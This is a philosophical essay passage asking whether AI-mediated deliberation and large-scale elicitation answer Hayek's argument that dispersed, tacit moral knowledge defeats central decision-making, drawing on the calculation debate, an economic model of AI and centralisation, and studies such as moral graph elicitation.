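# Can AI-Mediated Deliberation Solve the Problem of Dispersed Moral Knowledge?

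## Hayek's argument about knowledge and its moral version

The moral knowledge problem is the claim that the knowledge needed for good moral decisions is scattered among many people, and that no single decision-making body can bring it together. The claim adapts an argument from economics. In the 1930s and 1940s, the Austrian-born economist Friedrich Hayek argued that central planners could not run an economy well because millions of people each held a fragment of the knowledge the planners would need. Philosophers have since made a similar argument about justice, and it extends easily to any single institution, group or AI system that would settle moral questions for everyone.

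The claim is worth re-examining because AI systems can question far more people, and read far more of what people have written, than any planning office could. Researchers have also begun to use them for AI-mediated deliberation, group discussion in which an AI system gathers, summarises or reconciles what the human participants say. Whether such tools answer the moral argument depends on what the economic argument was, and economists took several decades to work that out.

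### The socialist calculation debate

The economic dispute, known as the socialist calculation debate, began with the Viennese economist Ludwig von Mises. In *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth*, Mises (1920) asked how a state that owned every factory, mine and railway would decide what to do with them. He granted that people could still trade consumer goods among themselves, so that a cigar might settle at five cigarettes, and that the planners might know exactly which goods people wanted most. But nobody would buy or sell machine tools or coal seams, so those things would have no prices. A farmer working alone can weigh more pasture against more hunting without much arithmetic, but a planner choosing between harnessing a river for electricity and extending a coal mine has to compare long chains of intermediate products. Mises argued that without prices for those products,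 the planner cannot tell which chain uses up less of what people value.

Oskar Lange, a Polish economist and a socialist, replied in 1936–37 that a planning board could set the missing prices itself. Jacek Kochanowicz describes the scheme in his introduction to the 1990 edition of Mises's essay. Households buy consumer goods in an ordinary market. Managers of state enterprises take the board's prices for inputs as fixed, choose the cheapest way of producing, and expand output until one more unit costs as much to make as it sells for. The board watches for shortages and gluts. Lange, looking back in an essay that appeared in 1967, after his death, restated the rule for correcting prices: begin anywhere, raise a price whenever demand exceeds supply, lower it in the opposite case, and repeat. In symbols,

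new price = old price + k × (quantity demanded − quantity supplied),

where k is a positive number that sets the size of each step. If the process settles down (Lange noted that economists had simply assumed it would), it settles where supply equals demand for every good at once, and those are the prices that textbook theory assigns to a perfectly competitive market. The Italian economist Enrico Barone had written down the equations for such prices in 1908, and doubted that anyone could solve them in practice. Lange's board would grope its way to the solution. He was confident enough to propose a statue of Mises for the hall of the Central Planning Board, in thanks for having raised the question.

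Hayek (1945) argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* that if one mind had all the relevant information about what people want and what resources exist, finding the best use of those resources would be a matter of pure logic. But each person knows only a little, and what different people know is often contradictory. Society's problem is therefore how to use knowledge that nobody possesses as a whole, and Hayek thought that prices did this remarkably well. In his example, a source of tin fails, or somebody finds a profitable new use for tin. The price rises, so manufacturers use less tin, some switch to substitutes, and the makers of those substitutes adjust in turn. Hardly any of them know which event raised the price, but they can respond to it without knowing.

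In the same essay, Hayek complained that an economist who treats all this knowledge as given to a single mind assumes the problem away. He was writing about Joseph Schumpeter and mentioned Lange only in passing, but later economists of the Austrian school, the tradition of Mises and Hayek, used the point against Lange. According to *Socialist Calculation Debate*, an article on Libertarianism.org, mainstream economists of the mid-twentieth century uncritically accepted that Lange had refuted Mises and Hayek. Lavoie (1981), in *Critique of the Standard Account of the Socialist Calculation Debate*, opened his attack on this view by warning that readers are likely to profoundly misunderstand an author whose theoretical framework differs sharply from their own. The framework he had in mind was general equilibrium theory, which describes a market at rest, with every price already right.

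The Austrians charge that Lange solved only a problem of computation. His board could find the right prices for a known list of goods and known ways of making them, but it could not find out what belonged on the list. Lange's later remarks make the charge look fair. In an essay published after his death, he wrote that if he were rewriting his 1930s essay, he would tell Hayek to put the equations on an electronic computer, which would solve them in less than a second. To an Austrian this misses the problem, because nobody has the numbers that go into the equations. Still, Lange's mid-century readers had some excuse for missing this. Israel Kirzner, an Austrian economist, concedes that his own side realized only gradually, during the debate, that its case depended on markets being a process of discovery.

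The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Friedrich Hayek* separates three difficulties that a planner might have. The planner might lack the computing power to work out the answer, or might lack access to the information. Or the information might not exist, because there is no truth about what a price should be until buyers and sellers act. A faster computer helps only with the first difficulty. According to the entry, the third difficulty gives the most charitable reconstruction of Hayek's argument, though he may not have stated it explicitly.

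### Dispersed, local and tacit knowledge

Knowledge can be hard to centralise for several distinct reasons. Some of it is merely dispersed. If a thousand people each know one easily stated thing, somebody would have to ask all of them to collect it.

Other knowledge concerns what Hayek called the particular circumstances of time and place. His examples include a shipper who earns his living by filling the empty holds of tramp steamers and an estate agent whose knowledge is almost entirely of temporary opportunities. Either could state what he knows in a sentence, but that information may be useless by evening. A central office also tends to receive such knowledge as statistics. Hayek pointed out that statisticians have to lump together items that differ in location or quality, even though the decision may depend on those differences. He accepted that well-chosen experts might hold the best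 scientific knowledge, but he rejected the idea that all knowledge is scientific.

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that a person uses in judging or acting but cannot fully put into words. The term comes from Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian-born chemist turned philosopher, who summarised the idea as "we can know more than we can tell". A cyclist stays upright without being able to say how, and a beginner who memorised everything the cyclist could say would still fall off. Unlike the shipper's news about an empty hold, the cyclist's skill lasts for decades, but it cannot be passed on in a message.

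The same kinds of knowledge matter in ordinary moral life. A patient on a cancer ward might ask the night nurse whether he is dying. His notes record that he wants to be fully informed. The nurse knows that he asked the same question on Monday and changed the subject before anyone could reply, and that his daughter's flight lands on Thursday. She could write both facts down if anyone thought to ask her, though the second would be useless by Friday. Something in the way he asks tonight also persuades her that this time he wants an answer. If asked what it was, she would probably say that after twenty years you can just tell. An ethics committee could give her an excellent rule about honesty with patients, but she would still have to decide whether to tell him tonight.

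### The argument in its moral form

Hayek gave some support for extending his argument from markets to morals. He wrote that the difficulty of using knowledge that no one person has arises in nearly all social phenomena, including language and cultural inheritance, as well as in economics. The moral version of the argument has the following steps.

1. A good moral decision depends on knowledge of the people it affects and of their circumstances, as well as on general principles.
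2. Those people hold this knowledge in fragments, and nobody holds all of it.
3. Much of it concerns a particular time and place, and it goes stale, or loses the details that mattered, on its way to a central body.
4. Some of it is tacit, so the people who have it cannot put it into a report.
5. Some of it does not exist yet, because people find out what matters to them partly by choosing and living with the result.
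6. Whatever did reach a central body would be more than the body could take in and weigh.
7. A body that lacks the knowledge on which its decisions depend will usually decide badly.
8. Therefore a central body that settles moral questions for everyone will usually decide badly.

"Moral knowledge" in the opening premise covers at least three things: morally relevant facts (the daughter lands on Thursday), judgement in a particular case (tonight he wants to know), and moral concepts or principles (patients are entitled to the truth). The argument is strongest for facts and judgement. It is much weaker for principles, which people can write down and argue about anywhere. Some moral questions depend on little besides principles. For example, a government can ban torture without knowing the individual prisoners. So the more a decision depends on particulars, the more the conclusion applies to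 it, and someone who thinks that most of ethics consists of a few universal rules will not find it very troubling.

Gregory Robson makes this concession in the fullest earlier application of Hayek's argument to morality, his chapter "Justice Theorizing and Local Knowledge" in *Exploring the Political Economy and Social Philosophy of F. A. Hayek* (edited by Boettke, Lemke and Storr, 2018). He compares philosophers who write theories of justice to central planners. Robson argues that when these philosophers describe people as "citizens" or "rational animals", they leave out most of what determines what two actual people owe each other. Some of what they leave out is tacit, because a person may know how to treat another justly but, like the cyclist, be unable to say what they know.

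Robson adds that even if a theory has dealt with every fact that matters on its own, the remaining facts, each trivial by itself, may matter in combination. If Bill steals a shirt from Jane, its colour seems irrelevant until we learn that dark blue is the colour she loves, that this was her only dark blue shirt, and that Bill took it to upset her. A theorist can rightly reply that stealing in order to hurt someone is worse than plain stealing, but this holds only if other things are equal, and the people involved still have to work out whether they are.

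Robson concludes from this that theorists can defend general principles and supply criteria for judging afterwards whether a change was for the better, but mostly cannot make specific proposals that reliably fit real people. He expressly declines to say that theorists should leave justice solely, or even primarily, to those on the spot. His text does not support the stronger conclusion that no central body should decide moral questions.

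The idea also appears outside free-market thought. In *Situated Knowledge and Situated Values*, Haslanger (2023) reports one argument for letting oppressed people solve their own problems, which is that they have moral as well as empirical knowledge that others lack. *On the Circumstances of Justice* (2016) traces the need for justice to limits on what people know, whereas David Hume traced it to limits on their generosity.

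The argument applies to projects that vary widely in ambition. A national commission that writes one code of bedside conduct for every hospital is a modest case. A world government with authority over family life would be a larger one, as would a company that gave a single set of values to an AI system that hundreds of millions of people relied on for advice. The most ambitious is the long reflection, a proposal associated with the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord (*The Precipice*, 2020) and William MacAskill (*What We Owe the Future*, 2022). Humanity would first make itself safe from catastrophe, then spend a long period, perhaps centuries, working out what is worth pursuing before taking irreversible steps such as settling other star systems.

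Both authors imagine the long reflection as a wide and open debate rather than the work of a committee, and MacAskill in particular worries about any one set of values becoming fixed too early. The moral knowledge problem applies to the long reflection only to the extent that the process ends in one answer that everybody then carries out. Such an answer would require an extreme amount of knowledge, because it would have to suit people, most of them not yet born, in every kind of circumstance, and nobody could take it back.

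### The missing price

Hayek not only argued against planning but also explained how people could coordinate without it. He thought the man on the spot needed both local knowledge and a way to learn how his decisions fitted into everyone else's, which prices provided. Without prices, decentralisation loses much of its appeal. The analogy with morals is weakest here, because morals have no agreed counterpart to price.

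Robson thinks the lack of a moral equivalent to prices makes matters worse for the theorist. Socialist planners could at least look up prices on international markets, whereas nothing comparable shows who owes what to whom. Gogoll (2026), in *The Ethical Knowledge Gap*, makes the same observation about ethical knowledge inside software companies. But if the nurse has no signal that sums up how her choices affect people she will never meet, then leaving moral decisions to people like her may also produce bad results. Hayek asked which system would make fuller use of the knowledge that exists. The premise that a poorly informed central body decides badly does not answer that question, because it does not show that the alternative is better.

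Profit and loss have no moral equivalent either. A firm that misjudges its customers loses money and has to change or close, but people who misjudge what they owe others may never find out. Slave plantations ran at a profit for generations, and their accounts showed no sign of the wrong. Custom, law, reputation and conscience do some of what prices do, since they let a person act on the experience of others without knowing its source. But they work slowly and often serve whoever has the most influence over them.

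Mises raises an objection from the opposite direction. He knew that money calculation leaves out health, honour and the beauty of a waterfall that a new waterworks would spoil, but this did not worry him. He thought people value such things directly and so can weigh them without a common unit. A man who must choose between his honour and his livelihood "knows his plain duty". In his view, people need calculation for goods like steel and coal, which they want only for the sake of something else. If he is right, the difficulty described in the moral version does not exist. But Mises was describing one person's choice. He also held that the values different people place on a thing are not immediately comparable until exchange gives them a common measure. A central body deciding for everyone has to compare the waterfall's worth to the walker with the water's worth to the town, without exchange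 to provide that measure. Mises's argument therefore does not apply to the central body, although it does suggest that individuals deciding for themselves are better placed than the lack of a moral price might imply.

### Four obstacles, and what would remove them

In the numbered argument, a central body faces four obstacles. It has to collect dispersed knowledge, put tacit knowledge into a form it can use, process all of it, and have knowledge that does not yet exist. AI might ease any of these obstacles without removing it, but discussions of the subject tend to treat easing an obstacle as removing it.

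| Obstacle | Easing it | Dissolving it |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting dispersed knowledge | The body hears from far more people than before | Whatever affected people could report, and that bears on the decision, arrives in time to be of use |
| Getting tacit knowledge into usable form | The body learns something from examples and conduct that people could not have told it | The body judges particular cases as well as the people with the skill do |
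| Processing it all | The body works from fuller material and cruder summaries disappear | The body weighs everything without losing a detail that would have changed the decision |
| Having knowledge that does not yet exist | The body forecasts some of what people will come to value | The body has, beforehand, what people would otherwise learn only by living with the choice |

Dissolving the moral knowledge problem would mean that a central body no longer knew less than the people whose lives it was deciding about. Its knowledge would not have to be perfect, just as Hayek never claimed that prices adjust perfectly, only that people guided by them move in the right direction. But the body would have to overcome all four obstacles, at least for the decisions it proposed to take, because each blocks a different part of what it needs. When a decision depends on facts that people can readily state,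 collecting and processing them may be enough. Doing that very well would get the daughter's flight and Monday's conversation into the patient's file, but the committee still would not know what the nurse heard in his voice.

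## The claim that AI has overturned the economic argument

If AI could remove some of the four obstacles for an economic planner, it might do the same for a central body that settled moral questions. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford and Zoë Hitzig of OpenAI and the Harvard Society of Fellows make the fullest economic case in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (2025), a book chapter whose title echoes Hayek's 1945 essay. They argue that future AI systems able to do all the cognitive work people do will weaken two reasons for leaving decisions to the person on the spot. They expect a headquarters to be able to acquire knowledge that only local people used to have, and to process far more of it. They cite earlier discussions in the same spirit, including the economist Daron Acemoglu's 2023 essay "Would AI-Enabled Centralized Control Work?"

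In *Could AI Undermine Hayek's Point About the Limits of Central Planning*, the conservative American blog Hot Air (2026) quoted a newspaper column that credited the economists Brynjolfsson and Hitzig with showing how AI had "upended" Hayek. Their chapter makes a narrower claim. They write in the published abstract that AI "can shift" the best place for control, and their model concerns who should own the assets of a business. By contrast with the column, the AI company Thinking Machines cites Hayek to argue that planning fails because of the nature of productive knowledge and not for lack of intelligence, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted by DBx (2026) on the blog Café Hayek.

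### A café chain and its headquarters

One of their examples is a chain of cafés in which a headquarters deals with a local manager at each café. The shop and its ovens are one asset, and the manager's knowledge of what the neighbourhood likes to eat is another. The model is meant to show who should own the shops.

The answer depends on how much effort the manager puts into learning the neighbourhood's tastes. No contract can oblige her to learn them, so she will work at it only as far as she expects to gain. She and the headquarters bargain over the proceeds afterwards. If she owns the café, she can threaten to carry on alone, which lets her ask for more and gives her a reason to make the effort. If the headquarters owns it, she can't make that threat, so she has less reason to try.

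Two numbers describe the trade-off. The coordination gain, λ, is the factor by which a manager's extra effort becomes more valuable when the headquarters directs several cafés together, and it equals 1 if coordination adds nothing. Local autonomy, α, is the share (from 0 to 1) of the value of her extra effort that the manager could get without the headquarters.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig assume that the parties divide the surplus by the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that pays each party the average of what it adds over every order in which the parties could join. With two managers and a headquarters, a given manager joins before the headquarters in half of the orders, so what she could earn alone has a weight of 1/2. She joins when only the headquarters is there in one order out of six. Let v be the value of her extra effort when she and the headquarters work with her café alone. If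 the headquarters owns both cafés, this part of her incentive is λv/6. If she owns her own, it is v/6 + αv/2. Centralising gives her the stronger incentive when

λ/6 > 1/6 + α/2, or λ > 1 + 3α.

So if a manager could get half the value of her effort on her own, coordination would have to multiply that value by more than 2.5 to meet the condition. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because the headquarters also works harder when it owns more.

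All this assumes that the headquarters can use the cafés it owns. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig model Hayek's argument by assuming that it cannot, because an oven is worthless to someone who does not know what to bake, and only the local manager can know that. A headquarters that owned both cafés but had the cooperation of only one manager could run only one of them. The pair would then gain nothing from coordination, but the manager would still have an incentive to own her café, so local ownership always produces the larger surplus.

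AI then makes the knowledge transferable. The headquarters can acquire the oven and the knowledge of what to bake together, and the earlier condition applies again. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig list three ways this is happening: software digitises records, AI systems learn skills from transcripts and eye-tracking data, and AI systems find patterns that no person could have listed. A shopkeeper might once have known better than a distant executive which trucks were travelling half-empty, or which customer always bought peppermint ice cream, but Walmart's analysts can now work out such things from till records.

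These examples are plausible, but the effect of AI is an assumption in the model. Knowledge either stays with the manager or can move freely, and the equations don't determine which. The examples also involve different kinds of knowledge. Half-empty trucks, like the empty ship's holds in Hayek's essay, are facts that are easy to state and go out of date. Till records can capture facts of that kind without capturing what an experienced manager sees in a customer's face.

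### Adding a limit on processing

A headquarters that could acquire everything might still be unable to think about it all. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig therefore extend the model to N managers, all alike, and a headquarters that can process at most K of their N cafés. The weight on a manager's pairing with the headquarters becomes w = (N − 1)/(2(N + 1)), while the weight on what she could earn alone stays at 1/2. Summing over the managers, centralising is better if Kλw > N(w + α/2), which rearranges to

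λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

Suppose there are ten cafés and α is 0.5. The expression in the second bracket is then 1 + 0.5 × 11/9, or about 1.61. If headquarters can process only two cafés, this is multiplied by five, so coordination would have to raise the value of effort about 8.06 times. If it can process all ten, the threshold falls to about 1.61 times.

| Coordination gain needed, with ten cafés | K = 2 | K = 5 | K = 10 |
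|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0 (a manager achieves nothing alone) | 5.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| α = 0.5 | 8.06 | 3.22 | 1.61 |
| α = 1 (a manager loses nothing alone) | 11.11 | 4.44 | 2.22 |

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that AI is raising K quickly. By some estimates, conscious human reasoning handles as little as 60 bits per second, whereas by 2025 language models could take in hundreds of pages at once and look up more facts as needed.

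The steep fall in the table comes partly from a harsh assumption that a café adds nothing to the manager's pairing with the headquarters if the headquarters owns it but cannot process it. If the café kept its ordinary value instead, the same algebra would put the threshold for K = 2 and α = 0.5 at about 4.06. That is still well above 1.61, so the threshold would still fall as processing power increased. But extra processing power cannot lower the threshold below the value in the final column, which is 1 + α for a very large number of cafés. Once the threshold reaches that minimum, the outcome depends on how much coordination is worth.

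The model also captures only part of what Hayek had in mind. He thought the person on the spot would decide better because she knew more. In the model, once that knowledge has moved, local ownership helps only because the manager tries harder.

### Countervailing forces and the evidence from shops

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig consider three forces that might keep decisions local, one of which is that some knowledge may be hard to codify. They write that people still read faces better than machines do and cope better with rare cases that appear in few records. They add that human preferences are a form of knowledge that machines may never learn perfectly. They reply that these objections amount to rejecting the premise of the book, which is that AI will eventually match people at everything cognitive. The slides for their talk give the same reply: "Yes – but fights the premise of the workshop!"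 (Hitzig and Brynjolfsson 2025). That is fair for a conference on transformative AI, but it gives anyone who doubts the premise no reason to accept the conclusion.

The next force is the time signals take to travel. A rover on Mars has to act without waiting for Earth, and even an economy run entirely by machines might keep some decisions local for the same reason. They accept this but expect much more centralisation than today. The last force is that people may not want centralisation. Competition law could break up large firms, professional licensing could require a human in charge, and people may prefer human judges or therapists even where nothing requires it. On the slides, they attribute the legal limits more to politics and law than to economics.

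In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a published comment on the chapter, the University of Toronto economist Goldfarb points out that knowledge could also move from the centre to local operators. A franchise's headquarters has much tacit knowledge about marketing and supply chains, while the local owner often follows a manual. With AI, the owner might do without the headquarters. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig allow for this possibility, but expect centralisation to prevail where coordination matters a great deal.

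Their evidence comes largely from American retailing. In the 1980s Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system at headquarters to instruct each shop when to mix dough, which varieties to promote and when to hand out free samples. Walmart began linking its stores by satellite in 1987, and central managers came to decide what each store would stock. The four largest retailers' market share rose from less than 15% in the 1970s to over 40%.

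This is weak support for a claim about AI. Most of it predates the technology, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig partly concede this problem when they write that trends to date need not predict what more powerful AI will do. Market share also doesn't measure how centralized a company's decisions are. They cite research by Dominic Smith and Sergio Ocampo, who attribute most of the rise in national retail concentration since 1990 to chains spreading into new areas, and a chain can open in another town without taking any decision away from its existing managers. Mrs. Fields is better evidence, because its headquarters did take over the managers' planning. But it shows only that a computer could schedule cookie production, not that it could acquire everything a good manager knows.

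### Whether the knowledge exists to be moved

Sinclair Davidson, an economist at RMIT University, defended Mises and Hayek eighteen months before the chapter appeared. In *The economic institutions of artificial intelligence*, Davidson (2024) accepts that AI relieves planners of much of the burden of storing and processing information, but denies that it gives them what he calls contextual knowledge, some of which exists only in the situation where somebody has to act. In an example he borrows from the economist Lynne Kiesling, a person asked out of the blue what they would pay for a can of sparkling water probably could not say. They find out at an airport, with a free drinking fountain nearby and a can on sale for $1.99, or at a café after walking five miles in the heat.

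The example is not very strong as a point about prediction. Davidson grants that a system with weather data and sales records could forecast the demand for cold drinks, and a café chain needs little more than that. He also relies on a 2023 finding that language models could not generalise beyond their training data, and evidence of that kind dates quickly. But his main point does not depend on what AI could do in 2023. If the walker settles on a price only when she reaches the counter, there is nothing to transfer beforehand. Masala's *Algorithms and the Abuse of Reason* (2024) likewise attributes the limit to information that does not yet exist, not to computing power. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig do not answer this objection, because the manager in their model has her knowledge from the start.

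Davidson also responds to the socialist argument that a country can plan its economy because a firm as large as Walmart can plan, which, as Masala recounts, Leigh Phillips and Michal Rozworski made in *The People's Republic of Walmart* (2019). Following the Austrian economist Murray Rothbard, Davidson replies that firms can plan because there are markets outside them. A company can tell whether one of its divisions is wasting steel because other people buy and sell steel, which gives it a market price. If one firm owned everything, it would have no such prices and would be in the position that Mises described in 1920.

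The same point limits what the café model can show. Its surplus is most naturally money, and the managers presumably buy flour at a market price. The model may explain why a chain should own more cafés, but not how anyone would run an economy without prices. Goldfarb says he has "quibbles" with the leap from the model to sweeping conclusions about Hayek and socialism.

### A simulated planner against a simulated market

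A computer simulation seems to offer a more direct test. In *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning*, Fernández Salguero (2026) examines a program that generates artificial economies with 150 sectors and 140 firms and lets different systems run them. Despite the word "polycentric", which refers to having several partly independent centres of decision, the planner is a single algorithm. It sees demand with a small error and then solves

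x = Ax + d,

where d is what final users want, A records how much each sector needs from the others, and x is the total each sector must produce. In the rival market, firms respond over ten rounds to prices that adjust by much the same rule as Lange's. A third system, called the meta-market, adds smoother price changes and a larger reserve supply.

A separate part of the program then scores each system on eleven kinds of loss, including unmet need, inequality, rights violations and environmental damage, under 25 random weightings. Across ten economies the planner's average loss was 0.102, against 0.307 for the market and 0.268 for the meta-market. In five further economies the figures were 0.110, 0.313 and 0.270. The planner beat the meta-market in every economy under every weighting, and a search found no conditions that would reverse the result.

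Fernández Salguero then explains why the result is unimpressive. The program assigns firms to sectors at random and never lets new ones enter, so in a typical economy 61 of the 150 sectors have no firms. The planner uses information about which sectors supply which, but the firms do not. The planner also has a rule that tries to meet at least 94% of essential demand, which is one outcome the scoring rewards, and the program sets the planner's rights violations to zero. In a simulated fuel shortage, unmet essential demand was about 8% under the planner and 78% under the market. Fernández Salguero attributes the difference to the priority rule and the crude market, and notes that a decentralised system could also have had emergency reserves or rationing.

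The most important flaw is that the planner receives an average of the hidden local information, which Hayek said would be hard to collect. Fernández Salguero concedes that the program compares different algorithms but "not yet a common discovery problem", in which both planners and firms would have to find out what they needed to know. The program therefore does not weaken Hayek's argument. It does support Lange's confidence in computers, since it solved the production equations for an economy of 2,600 sectors in under a hundredth of a second.

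### What carries over to moral decisions

Applying the café model to moral questions, which it wasn't designed for, shows which moral decisions it fits. It best fits cases like kidney exchange. Suppose a woman wants to give a kidney to her husband, but their blood types don't match, and another couple has the same problem. If each donor is a match for the other's partner, the two couples can swap. Neither couple can do anything alone, so α is close to zero, and somebody with both sets of records has to find the match. The facts are medical and easy to write down, and almost everyone agrees that more successful transplants are better. If a central registry can process all the records, centralising is the better choice under the model for any coordination gain, however small.

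The nurse deciding whether to answer a dying patient is nearly the opposite case. Her choice hardly depends on what nurses on other wards do, and she can do most of the good without the ethics committee, so λ and α are both near 1. For ten wards and a committee with unlimited processing power, the threshold in the table is 2.22. Coordination might help, since patients would be treated more equally and families would know what to expect. But it is hard to believe that it would more than double the value of the nurse's efforts, although nobody has a unit for measuring that value.

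In moral matters, coordination could also make things worse (λ could be less than 1), although the model assumes it never does. If every ward followed a single rule for telling patients the truth and the rule turned out to be bad, they would all make the same mistake, and there would be no ward doing otherwise to compare them with.

Ownership of knowledge is harder to translate. In the model every asset has exactly one owner, but a nurse who tells the committee what she has noticed still knows it herself. The model also gives control to whoever would produce the most with it, and moral authority often does not work that way. A patient may refuse an operation even if his surgeon could better predict how he will feel about it in a year. His right to refuse does not depend on his being the best informed, so a central body that knew more would not gain the right to decide for him. Brynjolfsson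 and Hitzig allow that people may want humans in charge of "meaning-laden decisions", but they treat this as a preference that might limit centralisation. The patient has a claim against anyone who would overrule him.

The part about effort applies better to moral knowledge, and it counts against centralising. A nurse who knows the decision is hers has a reason to remember what the patient asked on Monday. If a committee's software decides, she has less reason to notice such things, and the software may eventually have less information to use. She might still pay attention because she cares about the patient, which no bargaining model would predict. But Brynjolfsson and Hitzig similarly worry that centralisation will weaken people's incentives to acquire skills across the economy.

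The model covers three of the four obstacles and leaves out the fourth, that some knowledge does not yet exist. Making knowledge transferable would address the problems of collecting it and putting tacit knowledge into usable form, and a larger K would address the problem of processing it. The model shows what would follow if AI made both changes, but the case that it will make them rests on the examples.

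The greatest difficulty is that people who disagree about how to live have no common quantity like the monetary surplus, which the café owners and their headquarters all want to increase even if they quarrel over how to divide it. In the passage that Davidson quotes against Lange, Hayek described resources as serving "ends whose relative importance only these individuals know", so even in economics the planner did not know what to maximise. Fernández Salguero's program avoids the problem by trying many sets of weights, and its planner wins under all of them. But a weighted sum lets enough extra output make up for a violation of somebody's rights, and Fernández Salguero suggests that rights may have to work as limits that no gain can override. Choosing between those two ways of scoring is a moral decision that a central body would have to make before it had anything to maximise, and if it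 wanted to respect what people think, it would have to begin by asking them.

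## Asking very large numbers of people about their values

Elicitation, which means asking people about their views, values or experience, has always involved a choice between reach and depth. A poll can cover thousands of people but limits them to preset answers, while a human interviewer can follow up on a vague answer but can speak to only a few people a day. At 15 minutes each, a million interviews would take one interviewer working full time about 125 years. AI systems can conduct many interviews at once. The 80,508 interviews behind Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* took place in one week of December 2025, in 70 languages.

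That clearly eases the first of the four obstacles, collecting dispersed knowledge. How much it helps depends on what people can say when asked, and on whether their answers report something they already knew.

### From a question to a usable result

Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, invited everyone with a Claude account to take part. A version of Claude asked each person a fixed set of questions and chose its own follow-ups. The Next Web's *The largest AI survey ever reveals what humans actually want* reports that one question was what people would have AI do for them if they could wave a magic wand. Claude then sorted the answers into categories. According to ZDNet Korea's *8만 명이 AI에게 원하는 것은 더 나은 삶이었다* (2026), 18.8% of people most wanted to do better work, 13.7% wanted personal growth and 13.5% wanted help running their daily lives. Anthropic has human researchers check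 and interpret the themes the software finds.

In most exercises of this kind, somebody decides what to ask and whom, collects the answers, puts them into a common format and combines them by some rule. If the result is meant to guide an AI system, somebody also has to turn it into instructions or training data. Detail can be lost at any of these steps. An office worker in Colombia told the interviewer that working more efficiently had left time to cook with their mother the previous Tuesday, and in the percentages that answer is one entry among 80,508. Hayek made the same complaint about statistics, although researchers can go back to a transcript for detail that a ticked box doesn't record.

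Who is asked matters as much. Kirchner points out in *AI Use* that Anthropic heard only from people who already use AI, which may be why they reported more advantages than disadvantages. Conversations also miss much tacit knowledge, because they collect only what people can put into words.

### Moral graph elicitation

Most surveys collect opinions, but in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) tried to collect the values behind them. They wanted material specific enough to train a language model on, and they thought words like "freedom" and slogans like "pro-choice" were too vague. Borrowing from the philosopher Charles Taylor, they define values as criteria that people use in choosing and that are not merely instrumental. Someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend might want it to be open and to be quiet enough for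 a close conversation. Only the second criterion is a value, because it concerns something the person cherishes.

Each participant chose one of three questions that a user might put to a chatbot: a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what she should do, a parent asks how to make a 10-year-old do his homework, or a user asks what weapons the rioters used on 6 January 2021. A chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4 then asked the participant what an AI system should consider in its reply. People often began with a rule or a slogan, such as "Abortion is murder". The chatbot would ask what good the rule protects, when the participant had lived by it, or whom they admired for living by it and what that person would pay attention to.

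GPT-4 used the answers to write a values card with a title, a one-line summary and a list of what the person attends to when choosing. The participant could edit the card until it seemed right. The list distinguishes between values that share a name. For example, one person who cares about honesty attends to gaps in the evidence for what they say, while another attends to ways a listener might misunderstand them.

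The next stage was to compare the cards. GPT-4 picked out pairs of values in which the second might be an improvement on the first, and wrote a short story for each pair about someone who moved from the first to the second. Participants read three such stories and said whether the person in each had become wiser. Klingefjord and colleagues call value A wiser than value B in a given context if someone who has learned to choose by A no longer needs B there, because A makes clear what mattered about B or balances B with something else that matters. When most participants agreed, the researchers drew an arrow from the less wise value to the wiser one and labelled it with the context, for example "When advising someone in distress". The cards and arrows make up the moral graph.

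To find the winning values, they used PageRank, the method that Google's founders devised for ranking web pages. In its standard form,

score(v) = (1 − d)/n + d × Σ score(u)/L(u),

where n is the number of values, the sum covers every value u with an arrow to v, L(u) is the number of arrows leaving u, and d is usually 0.85. Suppose that participants judge A wiser than B, and D wiser than A. A and D have one arrow each, so a simple count would call it a tie. Under PageRank, the scores of B, A and D stand in the ratio 1 : 1.85 : 2.57, because D inherits some of the support for A. The researchers compare this to filling a job by asking everyone for the best person they know, then following the chain of referrals.

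The researchers ran the process with 500 Americans, chosen to match the population by age, sex and political affiliation. A typical participant took 15 minutes, and 97% ended up with a card. After the researchers merged duplicates, the graph had 85 values and 100 arrows, with only one small loop of circular judgements. Of the participants, 89.1% felt well represented. When shown where their own value had been placed in the graph, 89% thought its position was fair, including people whose value had ranked below another.

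### Whether "wiser" means better informed

These figures show that people liked the process, but participants can feel well represented by a graph that is wrong about abortion or homework. As evidence that the graph captures knowledge, the researchers point to a value called "Informed Autonomy". They used a language model to find 60 conversations with people who said they had had or considered an abortion, and this was the value those people expressed most often. As more participants' comparisons came in, it rose in the PageRank ordering, even though nobody had told the system that these people had relevant experience. It slipped slightly in a simple count of votes.

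If that happened reliably, it would be a good answer to part of Hayek's challenge, because a central body could find the people who know something without knowing in advance who they are. But this evidence covers only one value on one topic. The 60 conversations produced 20 different values, and only about 13 of the conversations (22%) produced this one. People who have faced a decision may also have learned what they needed at the time without learning what would be best for others.

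The stories are a more serious problem. GPT-4 wrote them to make the move from one value to the other look like a gain in wisdom, and participants then said whether it was one. Klingefjord and colleagues accept that a convincing story could sway people and that the model could bias their method. An obvious check is to have GPT-4 write an equally persuasive story in the opposite direction and see whether people still prefer the same value. Without that check, agreement among participants may partly reflect how persuasively GPT-4 writes.

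The graph is also sparse. Its 100 arrows cover less than 3% of the 3,570 possible pairs of its 85 values. At three stories each, 500 people can have made at most 1,500 judgements, an average of 15 per arrow.

Klingefjord and colleagues also asked participants which values would be wise to apply to the question they had chosen, and mixed in cards that other people had written for the other two questions. Participants picked cards written for their own question 38.2% of the time and cards written for a different one 38.3% of the time. The researchers take this as evidence that the values carry over to new situations. It might equally mean that the cards are too general to distinguish advice about abortion from advice about homework, and so have lost the details that made local knowledge worth collecting.

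### What AI companies have done with the answers

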